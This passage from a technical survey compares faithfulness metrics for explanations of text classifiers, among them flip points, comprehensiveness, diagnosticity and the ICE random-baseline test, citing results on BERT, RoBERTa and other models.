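Zafar and colleagues chose the rule because it is simpler than metrics based on the area under a curve. Crothers and colleagues chose it for its "simplicity and the lack of a priori parameters". The score is also easy to understand, for example that a tenth of the words had to be removed before the prediction changed. A comprehensiveness of 0.187 is hard to interpret without the starting probability and the score from removing words in random order.

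Nguyen also points out that the tester needs only the predicted class, so the metric works on a system that doesn't output its probabilities. Comprehensiveness and AOPC can't be used on such a system because they are calculated from the probabilities.

The rule also adapts to how much evidence each input contains, which no single *k* can do. If one adjective decides one review and thirty scattered phrases decide another, the tester can stop after one word in the first and continue in the second. But this difference also affects the score, so the second review will have a higher flip point even if both explanations are perfect.

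Serrano and Smith give the main theoretical reason for stopping when the prediction changes. They argue that the top items in a useful ranking should concisely explain the model's decision, and ideally be the smallest set of items whose removal would change it. The further down the ranking one has to go to change the decision, the less likely the ranking is to describe the items' importance. Since this argument is about the decision, the predicted class is the natural outcome to record.

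### How free of parameters is it?

Stopping when the prediction changes removes the need to set a budget, which is probably the hardest parameter to justify. The tester still has to make several other choices, such as what to replace removed features with, and some of these can change the result as much as a budget can.

The score depends partly on the unit of removal. Nguyen deleted whole words, while Zafar and colleagues masked their language models' tokens, which can be parts of words. One of their examples splits "deftly" into "def" and "tly", so a tester can mask one part and leave the other. In some of Serrano and Smith's models the unit was a sentence, and most documents had ten or fewer, so the flip point in those documents could only move in steps of a tenth or more. A text of *n* units can't have a fidelity above 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.9 for ten words and 0.995 for two hundred.

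Testers can also remove several features at a time to run the model less often. In the ten-word review, removing two words at a time gives flip points of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Removing five at a time changes the class at the first check for both explanations, so both score 0.5 and the metric no longer shows a difference between them.

The tester also needs a rule for breaking ties. Many attributions give several words the same score, often zero, and the tester has to order those words by position or at random. If the class hasn't changed by the time the tester reaches them, that arbitrary order affects the flip point.

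Changing the decision threshold can reverse the ranking of A and B. A two-class model normally switches labels at 0.5, but its operator may want a different threshold. If a film site labels a review positive only when the probability is at least 0.7, B changes the label after one word and A after two. The flip points become 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, though the model's probabilities and both explanations are unchanged.

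How a metric handles inputs whose prediction never flips can matter even more. One of the classifiers Crothers and colleagues tested kept its prediction on 35% of film-review sentences, however many words were masked. They gave each of these sentences a flip point of 1, and the classifier's fidelity was 49.1%. If they had left these sentences out, as Serrano and Smith did with non-flipping documents, the average flip point of the rest would have been (0.509 − 0.35)/0.65, or about 0.24, and fidelity would have been about 76%.

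Both conventions have drawbacks. Scoring these inputs as 1 penalises an explanation even though the model may be the reason the prediction didn't flip. Leaving them out may reward an explanation that flips only the easy inputs, because the difficult ones don't count towards its average. Two explanations can also flip different inputs, so a fair comparison has to use the inputs that both flip, or report the share of non-flipping inputs next to the average.

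### Why the first flip may not last

The algorithm stops at the first change of class, but the class could change back if the tester continued. In Crothers and colleagues' masked film review, the probability of "positive" rose from 71.7% to 86.0% between the third masked word and the fourth. This classifier never changed its prediction, but with a cut-off of 75% it would have flipped at the third word and flipped back at the fourth.

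Because of recoveries like this, a tester can't rely on binary search to find the flip point. Binary search checks the midpoint of a range and then discards one half. If every flip lasted, it would need about ten runs for a text of 1,024 words, instead of up to 1,024. But suppose the predicted class of a ten-word review changes after two words, changes back after four, and changes again for good after eight. A binary search checks five words, finds the original class and discards everything below. It then checks eight and seven, and reports a flip point of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2. If the class had not changed again after the recovery, the search would have wrongly reported that the input never flips.

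A tester could instead define the flip point as the place after which the class never changes back. Whether that point exists depends on whether the model gives a blank input a different class from the original, because every ranking ends with a blank input. In the ten-word example, the blank review has a probability of 0.35 and counts as negative, so any ranking of a positive review must eventually flip it. A negative review flips only if its probability rises above 0.5 along the way, and it must then flip back by the end.

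The same asymmetry affects the ordinary flip point. Chan and colleagues note that a flip is less likely when the model predicts the same class for the original input and for an empty one, so the score partly reflects the model's bias towards certain classes. The asymmetry is reasonable in some tasks. Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it offensive, so a good filter should keep its prediction.

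### What the flip point leaves out

These metrics use only the point on the perturbation curve where the predicted class changes. Perturbing B's first word lowers the probability by 0.30, and perturbing A's lowers it by only 0.05, but neither drop affects the score because neither changes the class. So a method that finds the most influential word but ranks the rest badly may score no better than one that misses that word.

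A single crossing point can also be unstable. B's probability is 0.52 after three words and 0.51 after four, so the prediction only just stays positive. If all the model's probabilities were 0.03 lower, B would flip after three words, and A and B would get the same score. Comprehensiveness would not change, because the starting probability would also fall by 0.03. Averaging over many texts will reduce this instability, but it remains a problem when judging a single explanation.

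Metrics that only record flips also can't test whether an attribution correctly identifies evidence against the prediction. Some attributions identify words that count against the predicted class, such as "disappointment" in a review that a classifier labels positive. Removing those words makes the model more confident in its prediction, so the class doesn't change. Nguyen tested such words with AOPC instead. Deleting the words that LIME, word omission and gradients identified as opposing evidence raised the probability of the predicted class, while random deletions lowered it slightly.

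Serrano and Smith also point out that flips are not very informative in language modelling or translation, where a model chooses among thousands of possible words and almost any change might flip the choice. They suggest that such tasks would need a meaningful threshold for changes in the output, which would again give the tester a parameter to set.

### Following a ranking or finding the smallest set

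A flip-based metric only tries prefixes of the explanation's ranking: the top word, the top two words, and so on. The minimal deletion set is the smallest set of features, in any combination, whose removal changes the class, so it may not be one of these prefixes. Ten words have ten prefixes but 1,023 possible sets, and a hundred words have more than 10³⁰ possible sets. Serrano and Smith regarded the minimal deletion set as the gold standard for their test, but finding it would have taken too much computation.

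They compared rankings instead. If the gradient ranking flips a decision with four items and the attention ranking needs nine, those nine are certainly not the smallest set that flips it. But the comparison can't show that a ranking is optimal, because even one that beats all its rivals may still need more items than necessary.

The smallest set depends only on the model, the input and the stand-in, not on the explanation. Møller and colleagues' Minimal Deletion Set figures for a single classifier differed between explanation methods, so at most one of them can be the size of the smallest set, and the others are upper limits on it.

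It is also debatable whether a faithful ranking has to begin with the smallest set. Suppose that masking both "superb" and "moving" in a review changes the prediction, while masking either alone has little effect. An attribution that scores each word by its own effect may rank both low, and its flip point will then be high. The metric penalises the attribution for not showing which words the prediction jointly depends on, even though its scores for single words are accurate.

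### Changing the features instead of removing them

In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that removal itself makes the test ambiguous. They imagine two sentences that differ only in the last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. A model calls the first positive and the second negative, and both explanations name the last word. Deleting that word makes the inputs identical, so the model must give them the same class. One prediction therefore flips and the other doesn't, even though the explanations are equally good.

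In their counterfactual evaluation, the tester keeps the features that the explanation names and looks for new values that change the class. If a model predicts from someone's age, race and gender that they are a student, and the explanation names the age group "10–16", the tester tries every other age group. For words, which have too many alternatives, Ge and colleagues adjust the numerical vectors that represent them. They minimise

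Σ ‖*w*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ′‖² + α × *p*(original class), summed over the named words

where *w*ⱼ is the original vector of word *j* and *w*ⱼ′ the new one. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the model away from its prediction, and α sets the balance between them. The final score is the share of inputs whose class changed, divided by the average distance between the original and altered inputs.

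The usual flip-based test fixes the kind of change and alters more and more features until the class changes, whereas this one fixes the set of features and varies their values. For text, whether the prediction flips depends mostly on how much the word vectors change, rather than on which words are chosen. When Ge and colleagues could freely adjust the vectors, even randomly chosen words flipped the prediction for 87% of film reviews, compared with 92% for words chosen by Anchor, an established explanation method. The altered vectors also need not correspond to any real word.

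Ge and colleagues tested their score on logistic regressions, whose important features they knew, by ranking six ways of choosing features. On census data, the score based on labels alone gave exactly the right ranking, while removing the same features and counting flips gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.66 with the right one. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.94 for the counterfactual score, 0.83 for comprehensiveness and 0.77 for counting flips. These results are promising, but swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so the differences come from small changes in the order.

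### Fixed budgets that record a flip

Some metrics fix the number of features in advance but still record whether the class changed. The simplest is Chrysostomou and Aletras's test of the top-ranked word, which Chan and colleagues call DFMIT ("decision flip, most informative token"). The explanation scores 1 if removing that word changes the class and 0 otherwise. In the ten-word review, A and B both score 0, even though B's first word has six times the effect of A's.

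Such ties are common because removing one feature rarely changes the prediction. In Serrano and Smith's tests on models that weigh whole sentences, removing neither the sentence with the most attention nor a random one flipped the decision in 84% to 90% of documents. They found this surprising, given how few sentences most documents had. A likely reason is that several sentences in a document each contain enough evidence for its class.

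Ge and colleagues use a more general version, the decision flip ratio. The tester removes the same number of features, *k*, from every input and reports the share of inputs whose class changes. With *k* = 1, this is the average DFMIT score. The label-based comprehensiveness in Sun and colleagues' comparison of explanation types also counts flips, but with a budget that adapts to each input.

If predictions stay flipped as more features are removed, the decision flip ratios at all budgets show how many inputs flip after each number of removals. Suppose that four reviews of equal length flip after one, two, two and seven words are removed. The ratio is 25% at *k* = 1, 75% from *k* = 2 to *k* = 6, and 100% at *k* = 7. Adding up the share of reviews that have not yet flipped at each budget, starting from *k* = 0, gives 1 + 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 3, which is the average number of words removed. The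 ratio at a single budget of two words would not show that one review needed seven, and the average would not show that the other three needed only one or two.

The full curve shows both. For the posts that Arras and colleagues' network classified correctly at the start, accuracy after *k* deletions is one minus the decision flip ratio, so their accuracy curve is this curve turned upside down.

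## Which kind of metric better tells a good explanation from a random one?

Metrics with a fixed budget and metrics that stop at a flip can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues give a clear case from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They used four attribution methods to explain a small neural network's prediction for that sentence. They then ranked the four attributions by sufficiency and by DFFOT, the fraction of tokens removed before the class changes:

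| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by DFFOT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still uses this conflict to question whether faithfulness metrics agree. One example sentence can't show how common such conflicts are. Sufficiency also keeps the top words while DFFOT removes them, so the two metrics could have disagreed even with the same stopping rule. Still, anyone who gets conflicting scores like these needs a way to decide which metric to trust.

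### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues propose to judge a metric by how often it gives the better score to the better explanation. For a metric *F* and two explanations *u* and *v* of the same prediction, they define diagnosticity as

D(*F*) = P(*F* scores *u* better than *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Nobody can be sure that *u* is more faithful, as the condition requires. The paper therefore uses pairs in which *u* is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, and proves that this changes the result by less than ε. For example, if fewer than 5% of the pairs are the wrong way round, they can't move the average by more than five percentage points.

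To build each pair, Chan and colleagues drew a text at random and explained the model's prediction with one of six attribution variants, also drawn at random: LIME, word omission, and two versions each of saliency and integrated gradients. The other explanation gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. They assume that ε is small because the six variants use the model's outputs or gradients, while the random scores use neither.

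They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The datasets were SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and AG News (news items on four topics). One classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model, and the other was a simpler convolutional network, or CNN. The table gives the averages over the three datasets:

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
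|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| DFFOT | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| DFMIT | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

DFMIT checks whether removing the top-ranked token alone changes the class. Monotonicity and correlation measure how closely the importance scores follow the model's probability as the tester adds or removes tokens.

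With 8,000 pairs, sampling error on a single dataset is about one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the gap between comprehensiveness and DFFOT. Comprehensiveness was ahead in all six combinations, by 2.7 points for the CNN on IMDB and by 24.1 points for the CNN on AG News. Chan and colleagues conclude that metrics that record label changes are less effective than those that record probabilities. The one exception in their figures is the correlation metric, which scored slightly below DFFOT on BERT.

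They say DFMIT does poorly because most explanations get the same score. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments, removing the top token changed the prediction at most 14% of the time for recent methods, so the rest tied. They say DFFOT does poorly because it depends on the model's bias towards certain classes as well as on the explanation. They also suggest that comprehensiveness beat sufficiency on BERT because BERT's representation of each token depends on all the others, so removing a few important tokens disturbs the whole text. This last reason is less convincing, because sufficiency usually removes even more of the text.

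### The cost in model runs

The five runs for comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't include the one on the original text. DFFOT took 9.3 runs on SST, 30.0 on AG News and 78.7 on IMDB. Chan and colleagues care about the number of runs because a fast metric could check explanations while a system is in use.

The counts also show how far DFFOT goes through a text before it stops. The correlation metric takes one run per token, so its counts equal the average text lengths: 20.3 tokens on SST, 47.7 on AG News and 193.1 on IMDB. DFFOT needed about 46%, 63% and 41% as many runs. Stopping at the flip therefore saved only about half the runs, and many texts must have been badly damaged by the time the prediction flipped, if it flipped at all.

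### How ties affect the result

A pair counts as a success only if the metric gives the method's explanation a strictly better score than the random one, so a tie counts as a failure. DFMIT can score 8.1%, when tossing a coin would score 50%, because it has only two possible values and both explanations get a 0 in most pairs.

If a tie counted as half a success, DFMIT would score at most 54% on BERT (the 8.1% of clear successes plus half of the remaining 91.9%). The true figure would be a little lower, because in some pairs only the random explanation flips the prediction. DFMIT's success rate is therefore low mainly because most pairs are ties, not because it usually favors the random explanation.

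DFFOT also produces ties, either when two explanations flip the prediction after the same number of tokens or when neither flips it and both score 1. Chan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but ties could account for the gap between DFFOT and comprehensiveness. If 12% of the BERT pairs were ties, DFFOT's accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 77%, about the same as the overall figure for comprehensiveness. If each tie counted as half a success instead, about 18% of the pairs would have to be ties to close the gap.

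Ties on that scale are plausible, since 35% of sentences never flipped for one of Crothers and colleagues' classifiers. DFFOT also did better on whole reviews than on single sentences (72.0% against 65.2% on BERT). This would fit with short texts causing more ties, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

A tester judging a single explanation learns nothing from a tie. Ties matter less when comparing two methods over thousands of texts, because they shrink the difference between the two averages but don't reverse it. Chan and colleagues mention both uses, but diagnosticity only measures success on individual pairs.

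### Is the problem the stopping rule or the label?

Comprehensiveness and DFFOT differ both in when they stop and in what they record, so the gap between them can't show that a fixed budget is better than stopping at a flip. DFMIT and DFFOT both record label changes, and DFFOT, which stops at the flip, does far better (67.6% against 8.1% on BERT). DFMIT has a fixed budget and is the worst metric in the study.

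A fairer test would count label changes at the same five budgets that comprehensiveness uses. The label-based score in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is close to this, but none of Chan and colleagues' six metrics is. Their results therefore support recording probabilities more strongly than they support setting a budget.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which explains neural networks that plan vehicle routes one step at a time, comes closer to isolating what the metric records. It perturbs the location with the highest attribution, then records both whether the decision changes and how far the log-probability of the original choice falls. Perturbing that one location flipped 47% to 52% of decisions, so DFMIT's problem with ties is much smaller here than in text classification.

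The same paper repeats the test on untrained networks with random weights. The fall in log-probability was about ten times larger for the trained networks. Their flip rate was only about 1.7 times as high for one network design, though the ratio was about 3.5 or more for others. Log-probability therefore separates trained from untrained networks more clearly, but this may be partly because an untrained network can give all its options nearly equal probability. A tiny change can then flip its prediction while hardly moving the log-probability.

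Neither outcome helped much in choosing between explanation methods. Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (another gradient-based method) had flip rates within 0.02 of each other, although the methods highlighted different kinds of information.

A metric that follows the predicted label can also catch changes that a metric following only the original class's probability would miss. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that removing pixels can raise a rival class's probability enough to change the prediction, even if the original class's probability barely changes. This can't happen with two classes, so DFFOT should benefit most on AG News, the only one of Chan and colleagues' datasets with more than two. For the CNN, however, AG News was DFFOT's worst dataset, at 57.6% against 81.7% for comprehensiveness. Any advantage from following the label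 was too small to make up for DFFOT's other problems.

### How good are the "good" explanations?

Separating explanations from random scores is an easy test for a metric. A metric that reliably scores LIME above random numbers may still not show whether LIME or word omission is better, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. In the "cop story" example, both methods are probably better than random, but diagnosticity doesn't show which of the two is better.

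Some of the supposedly faithful explanations also resemble the metrics under test. A token's word-omission score is exactly its comprehensiveness with a budget of one token, and LIME also learns from the model's probabilities on texts with missing words. All six variants explain a probability rather than the label, which favours the metrics that record probabilities. Chan and colleagues report one figure for all six variants together, so readers can't tell from it how large this advantage is. Separate results for the gradient-based variants would help them estimate it.

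In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) repeat a broader version of this objection, which they credit to Ju and colleagues. On this view, removal metrics mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the metric, and people who use them are treating the metric as the truth.

The assumption that ε is small also matters, because the experiment can't distinguish a metric's errors from explanations that are less faithful than random scores. If 23% of the methods' explanations were less faithful than random scores, a perfect metric would have a measured diagnosticity of 77%, leaving ties aside. That is almost exactly the figure for comprehensiveness on BERT. A metric that ranked 23% of pairs wrongly would also get 77% if every pair contained a good explanation.

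Chan and colleagues show that comprehensiveness distinguishes informed rankings from random ones more reliably than DFFOT does. Testing whether it also responds to faithfulness requires a model whose correct explanation is known, and they suggest linear regression for future work. Nguyen had already tested the switching point on logistic regressions, and Ge and colleagues had tested comprehensiveness and a count of flips in the same way. *AttributionLab* (2023) used a controlled setting with known correct attributions and found that insertion and deletion scores agreed only partly with them when the network responded to unfamiliar inputs. A metric can therefore be sensitive to changes in an explanation and still score the wrong one higher.

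### ICE: comparing each explanation with random ones

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Chan and colleagues' comparison with a metric that stops when the prediction flips. Møller and colleagues report such a metric, but they use it to compare explanation methods and don't test the metric itself. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies diagnosticity to explanations written in words. Other recent work tests fixed-budget scores against random explanations, and its results are relevant to the assumption that ordinary methods beat chance.

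Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, run such a test for each explanation separately. The tester keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [*s*(top tokens alone) − *s*(blank)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(blank)]

Here *s* is the model's prediction score. In their example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 on the full text, 0.72 on the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 on a blank input. Retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The tester then repeats the calculation for 50 random token sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

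The random sets also provide a significance test. If *m* of *M* random sets do at least as well as the explanation, the p-value is (1 + *m*)/(*M* + 1).

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention and gradient attributions on four English datasets. They removed tokens in two ways. Deletion leaves only the top tokens. Retrieval infill fills the gaps with pieces of other texts from the same dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. The choice could change the verdict completely, as these win rates show:

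| Model, dataset and attribution | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than gradients with deletion but worse than random with infill, while the score for gradients hardly changes. But the first row is an extreme case. Across the 21 attention results on short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points.

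With deletion, 18 of ICE's 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful". Fourteen of them used gradients, which often gave the highest score to an opening word such as "a" and missed the adjectives. The label is too strong for some of the 18, because nine were within five points of 50%, and the reported confidence intervals for low win rates extend about five points either way. The lowest win rate, 29.5% for GPT-2 with gradients on e-SNLI, is unlikely to be due to chance.

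These results cast doubt on the assumption that an explanation from a known method is nearly always better than a random one. The assumption may still hold for Chan and colleagues' experiment, which used older models and mostly other attribution methods. Retention is just a rescaled version of sufficiency, so a low win rate may mean either that the explanation is bad or that this way of testing it is flawed.

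ICE also tests BERT, comparing explanations with 100 random sets per text. On SST, 11.4% of LIME's explanations were significantly better than random, while integrated gradients, attention and gradients produced none that were. On IMDB, the share was 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention and zero for LIME and integrated gradients. On three other datasets, no method produced any explanations that were significantly better than random.

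Those zeros are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty also correct for testing many texts at once. If they applied the correction across all 500 texts in a dataset, about 50 texts would have to reach that smallest value before any counted as significant. The reported rate would then be either zero or at least 10%, so a method that clearly beat chance on 40 texts would score zero.

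The budget also affects the comparison with random sets. For GPT-2 on German text, the gradient win rate fell from 54.5% when the tester kept 10% of the tokens to 42.0% at 50%, while the attention win rate rose from 47.2% to 66.6%. At 20%, the gradient win rate is 46.2% in this analysis, but elsewhere the paper reports 34.2% for what appears to be the same setting, with a confidence interval of 28.7% to 39.7%. Something other than the choice of texts must explain the difference, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

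### When random explanations score well

A metric can also wrongly score random explanations above those from real attribution methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows this for metrics that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random attributions scored 0.132 on the sufficiency version, where higher is better, while DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and saliency scored 0.087 to 0.089. The random attributions had higher values on average, so the metric kept 80 words for them and 18 to 21 for the three methods.

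Huang and Chan fixed this by rescaling each attribution until every method kept the same expected share of the text. They then varied that share and averaged the results. Random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency score on both language models they tested. This supports the case for removing equal amounts of input. A flip-based metric removes different amounts, but it doesn't have the same fault because the amount removed is the score.

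The comprehensiveness version was still poor at identifying random attributions. Random attributions averaged higher than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On SST, they ranked second on one model and first on the other. Even the better methods beat random attributions mainly when the retained share was above half.

Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity. Huang and Chan's study differs in using newer models, removing words at random with probabilities based on their scores, and comparing the model's whole output distribution instead of one class's probability. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the 2022 ranking of metrics holds for current language models.

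### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett avoid random explanations and use adversarial examples, which are small changes to a text that make the model predict another class. They argue that the model's reasons must have changed along with its prediction, so a faithful method should give the two texts different explanations. They measure the difference as

*d* = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is the rank correlation between the two attributions. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for a complete reversal.

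They produced the examples by swapping words for similar ones, by changing characters, and by changing details such as names and numbers. They kept only examples in which the model was at least 70% confident of the new class. The experiment covered two models, three datasets and six explanation methods, including SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the words. For BERT on SST, the results were:

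| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Adversarial distance, word swaps (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

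Plain gradients do better than gradient × input on both removal scores, but far worse on adversarial distance. Manna and Sett emphasise such disagreements, but the overall rankings are fairly close. The combined ranking from the three types of attack has a correlation of 0.66 with the combined ranking from comprehensiveness and sufficiency. LIME and SHAP do well on all of these metrics.

Manna and Sett describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, but it is doubtful that every method that fails is unfaithful. For Ge and colleagues' two sentences ending in "good" and "bad", the adversarial distance could be close to zero even though both explanations are right.

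The test may also favour methods that give negative scores to words that count against the prediction. When a two-class model switches from "positive" to "negative", a word that supported the old prediction now opposes the new one, so its score changes sign and the ranking tends to reverse. This would explain why several distances are well above 0.5. It also fits the results on AG News, which has four topics, so a change of class doesn't simply reverse the evidence. LIME's distance for BERT under word swaps was 0.64 there, compared with 0.74 on SST.

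## Can scores be compared between different models?

Most of the comparisons so far kept the model fixed and changed the explanation. When one explanation scores better than another on the same classifier, the difference comes from the order in which they rank the words, because the classifier responds to missing words in the same way for both. Researchers also apply one attribution method to two models and conclude that the model with the better score is more interpretable. But the models may differ in how many words they rely on, how confident they are and how they respond to missing words, and any of these can change the score.

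### Two copies of one classifier

Zafar and colleagues started with models that should be alike. They added a small classification network to four pretrained language models: BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and a smaller version of each. They trained every classifier twice on each of four datasets, starting the added layers from different random values. The two copies gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts.

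They compared the top quarter of the tokens in the two explanations for each text on which the copies agreed. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 68% for saliency, 65% for SHAP and 56% for integrated gradients. Two random quarters would score about 14%. In one film-review sentence that both copies classified as positive, the two sets of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn".

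Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the attribution methods, reasoning that models that behave identically should get identical explanations. But the copies are only known to agree on most labels. They may compute the same label in different ways, in which case two different explanations could both be faithful.

Later studies found more agreement with other attribution methods and units of text. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Its attribution method, ALTI, gave more consistent results across the ten than gradient-based methods did. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences, and in 53% of cases two copies had exactly the same sentences in their top quarter. Exact matches are more likely with sentences because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens.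 *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) trained its classifiers to be more robust, which raised the overlap between copies from 33–44% to 41–56%. None of these figures measures faithfulness directly, because a method that didn't use the model at all would produce the same explanation for every copy.

Zafar and colleagues also compared trained classifiers with untrained ones, made by replacing the weights of the added layers with random values. The table gives the average flip point for BERT on short biographies, which the classifier sorts into 28 professions:

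| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 3% |
| Flip point, SHAP | 15% | 9% |
| Flip point, integrated gradients | 24% | 17% |
| Flip point, saliency | 28% | 14% |
| Flip point, random order | 51% | 25% |

A lower flip point does not mean that a model is more interpretable. The untrained classifier has the lower flip point on every row, including the last, where the tokens are masked in a random order that contains no information about either model. The untrained classifier probably gives many professions similar probabilities, so masking a few tokens is enough to change which one ranks first.

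Attribution methods usually beat a random order even on untrained models. This worries Zafar and colleagues, but it isn't necessarily a fault, because an untrained network still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful explanation should identify them. Their recommendation to report scores for untrained models is still sensible, because it shows how much of a score doesn't depend on what the model learned. Methods can also score poorly on an untrained model. One untrained classifier gave every IMDB review the same class, so every method had a flip point of 99% or 100%.

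### Eight classifiers and one flip-based metric

Crothers and colleagues examined comparisons between trained models using eight classifiers from a public benchmark, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. The datasets were film-review sentences (SST-2), Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, Civil Comments (also about toxicity) and tweets about climate change. They explained the predictions with integrated gradients and calculated fidelity, which is one minus the average flip point, with texts that never flip given a flip point of 1.

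The table also gives each classifier's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally. The last column isn't in the paper. It follows from the two columns before it, assuming that both describe the same texts:

| Dataset | Model | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Texts that never flip | Average flip point of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
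| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Nearly all of that gap comes from texts whose prediction never flips. The earlier six-word review about "beautiful images" is one such text, so it scores zero however good its explanation is.

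### How often the prediction flips, and how soon

Fidelity combines two quantities that are easy to separate:

fidelity = share of texts that flip × (1 − average flip point of those texts)

For the Wikipedia comments, this gives 0.91 × 0.33 for BERT and 0.14 × 0.84 for RoBERTa. BERT's predictions flip far more often, but when RoBERTa's flip, they do so after about 16% of the tokens are masked, compared with 67% for BERT. The order of the two models therefore reverses if the average leaves out the texts whose prediction never flips. Crothers and colleagues interpret the fidelity scores to mean that, on average, 69.6% of the tokens must be masked before BERT changes its prediction and 88.2% before RoBERTa does, but these averages include the texts whose prediction never changed.

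The 16% doesn't show that RoBERTa has the better explanations, either. About 91% of the comments are inoffensive, and a good filter should keep its prediction for those when words are removed. RoBERTa's few flips may be mostly toxic comments that lost their insults, though the paper doesn't break them down by class. BERT flipped 91% of the texts, so it must have called many inoffensive comments toxic once enough words were missing. The two flip points are therefore based on largely different texts. RoBERTa's also comes from a small sample, about 28 texts if the 1,600 records were split evenly between the eight classifiers.

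Comparisons between models therefore need the same two separate numbers as comparisons between explanations: the share of texts that flip, which mostly describes the model and the dataset, and the average flip point of those texts. On the climate tweets, for instance, RoBERTa leaves more texts unflipped but still has the higher fidelity, because the texts that do flip need much less masking, and a single number would not show both differences.

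### Why the models respond differently to masked text

Crothers and colleagues think the models differ because masked texts are unlike anything in their training data. To test this, they represented each text by the average of the vectors in the network's second-to-last layer. As they masked more tokens, these representations moved away from the centre of the original dataset for both models on all four datasets. The representations also became more alike, presumably because the texts increasingly consisted of the same unknown-word token.

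This happens faster in shorter texts. The sampled SST-2 sentences averaged about 12 tokens, and masking just two put their representations well outside the region of ordinary sentences in a two-dimensional projection. The sampled Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so masking two made little difference, but changing a prediction usually required masking many more.

RoBERTa's representations of the Wikipedia comments drifted less than BERT's, which Crothers and colleagues suggest may be why so few of RoBERTa's predictions flipped. That is plausible, but this comparison covers two models on one dataset, and they didn't test whether reducing the drift would change the number of flips. The drift does show that many flips happen on inputs where there is no reason to expect different models to behave consistently.

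### Adversarial training

Yoo and Qi suggested that training a classifier on adversarial examples makes its explanations more faithful. They also found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and proposed that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues later tested the effect of adversarial training on a larger scale, with 32 classifiers, one for each combination of the four datasets, the two models and four attack methods.

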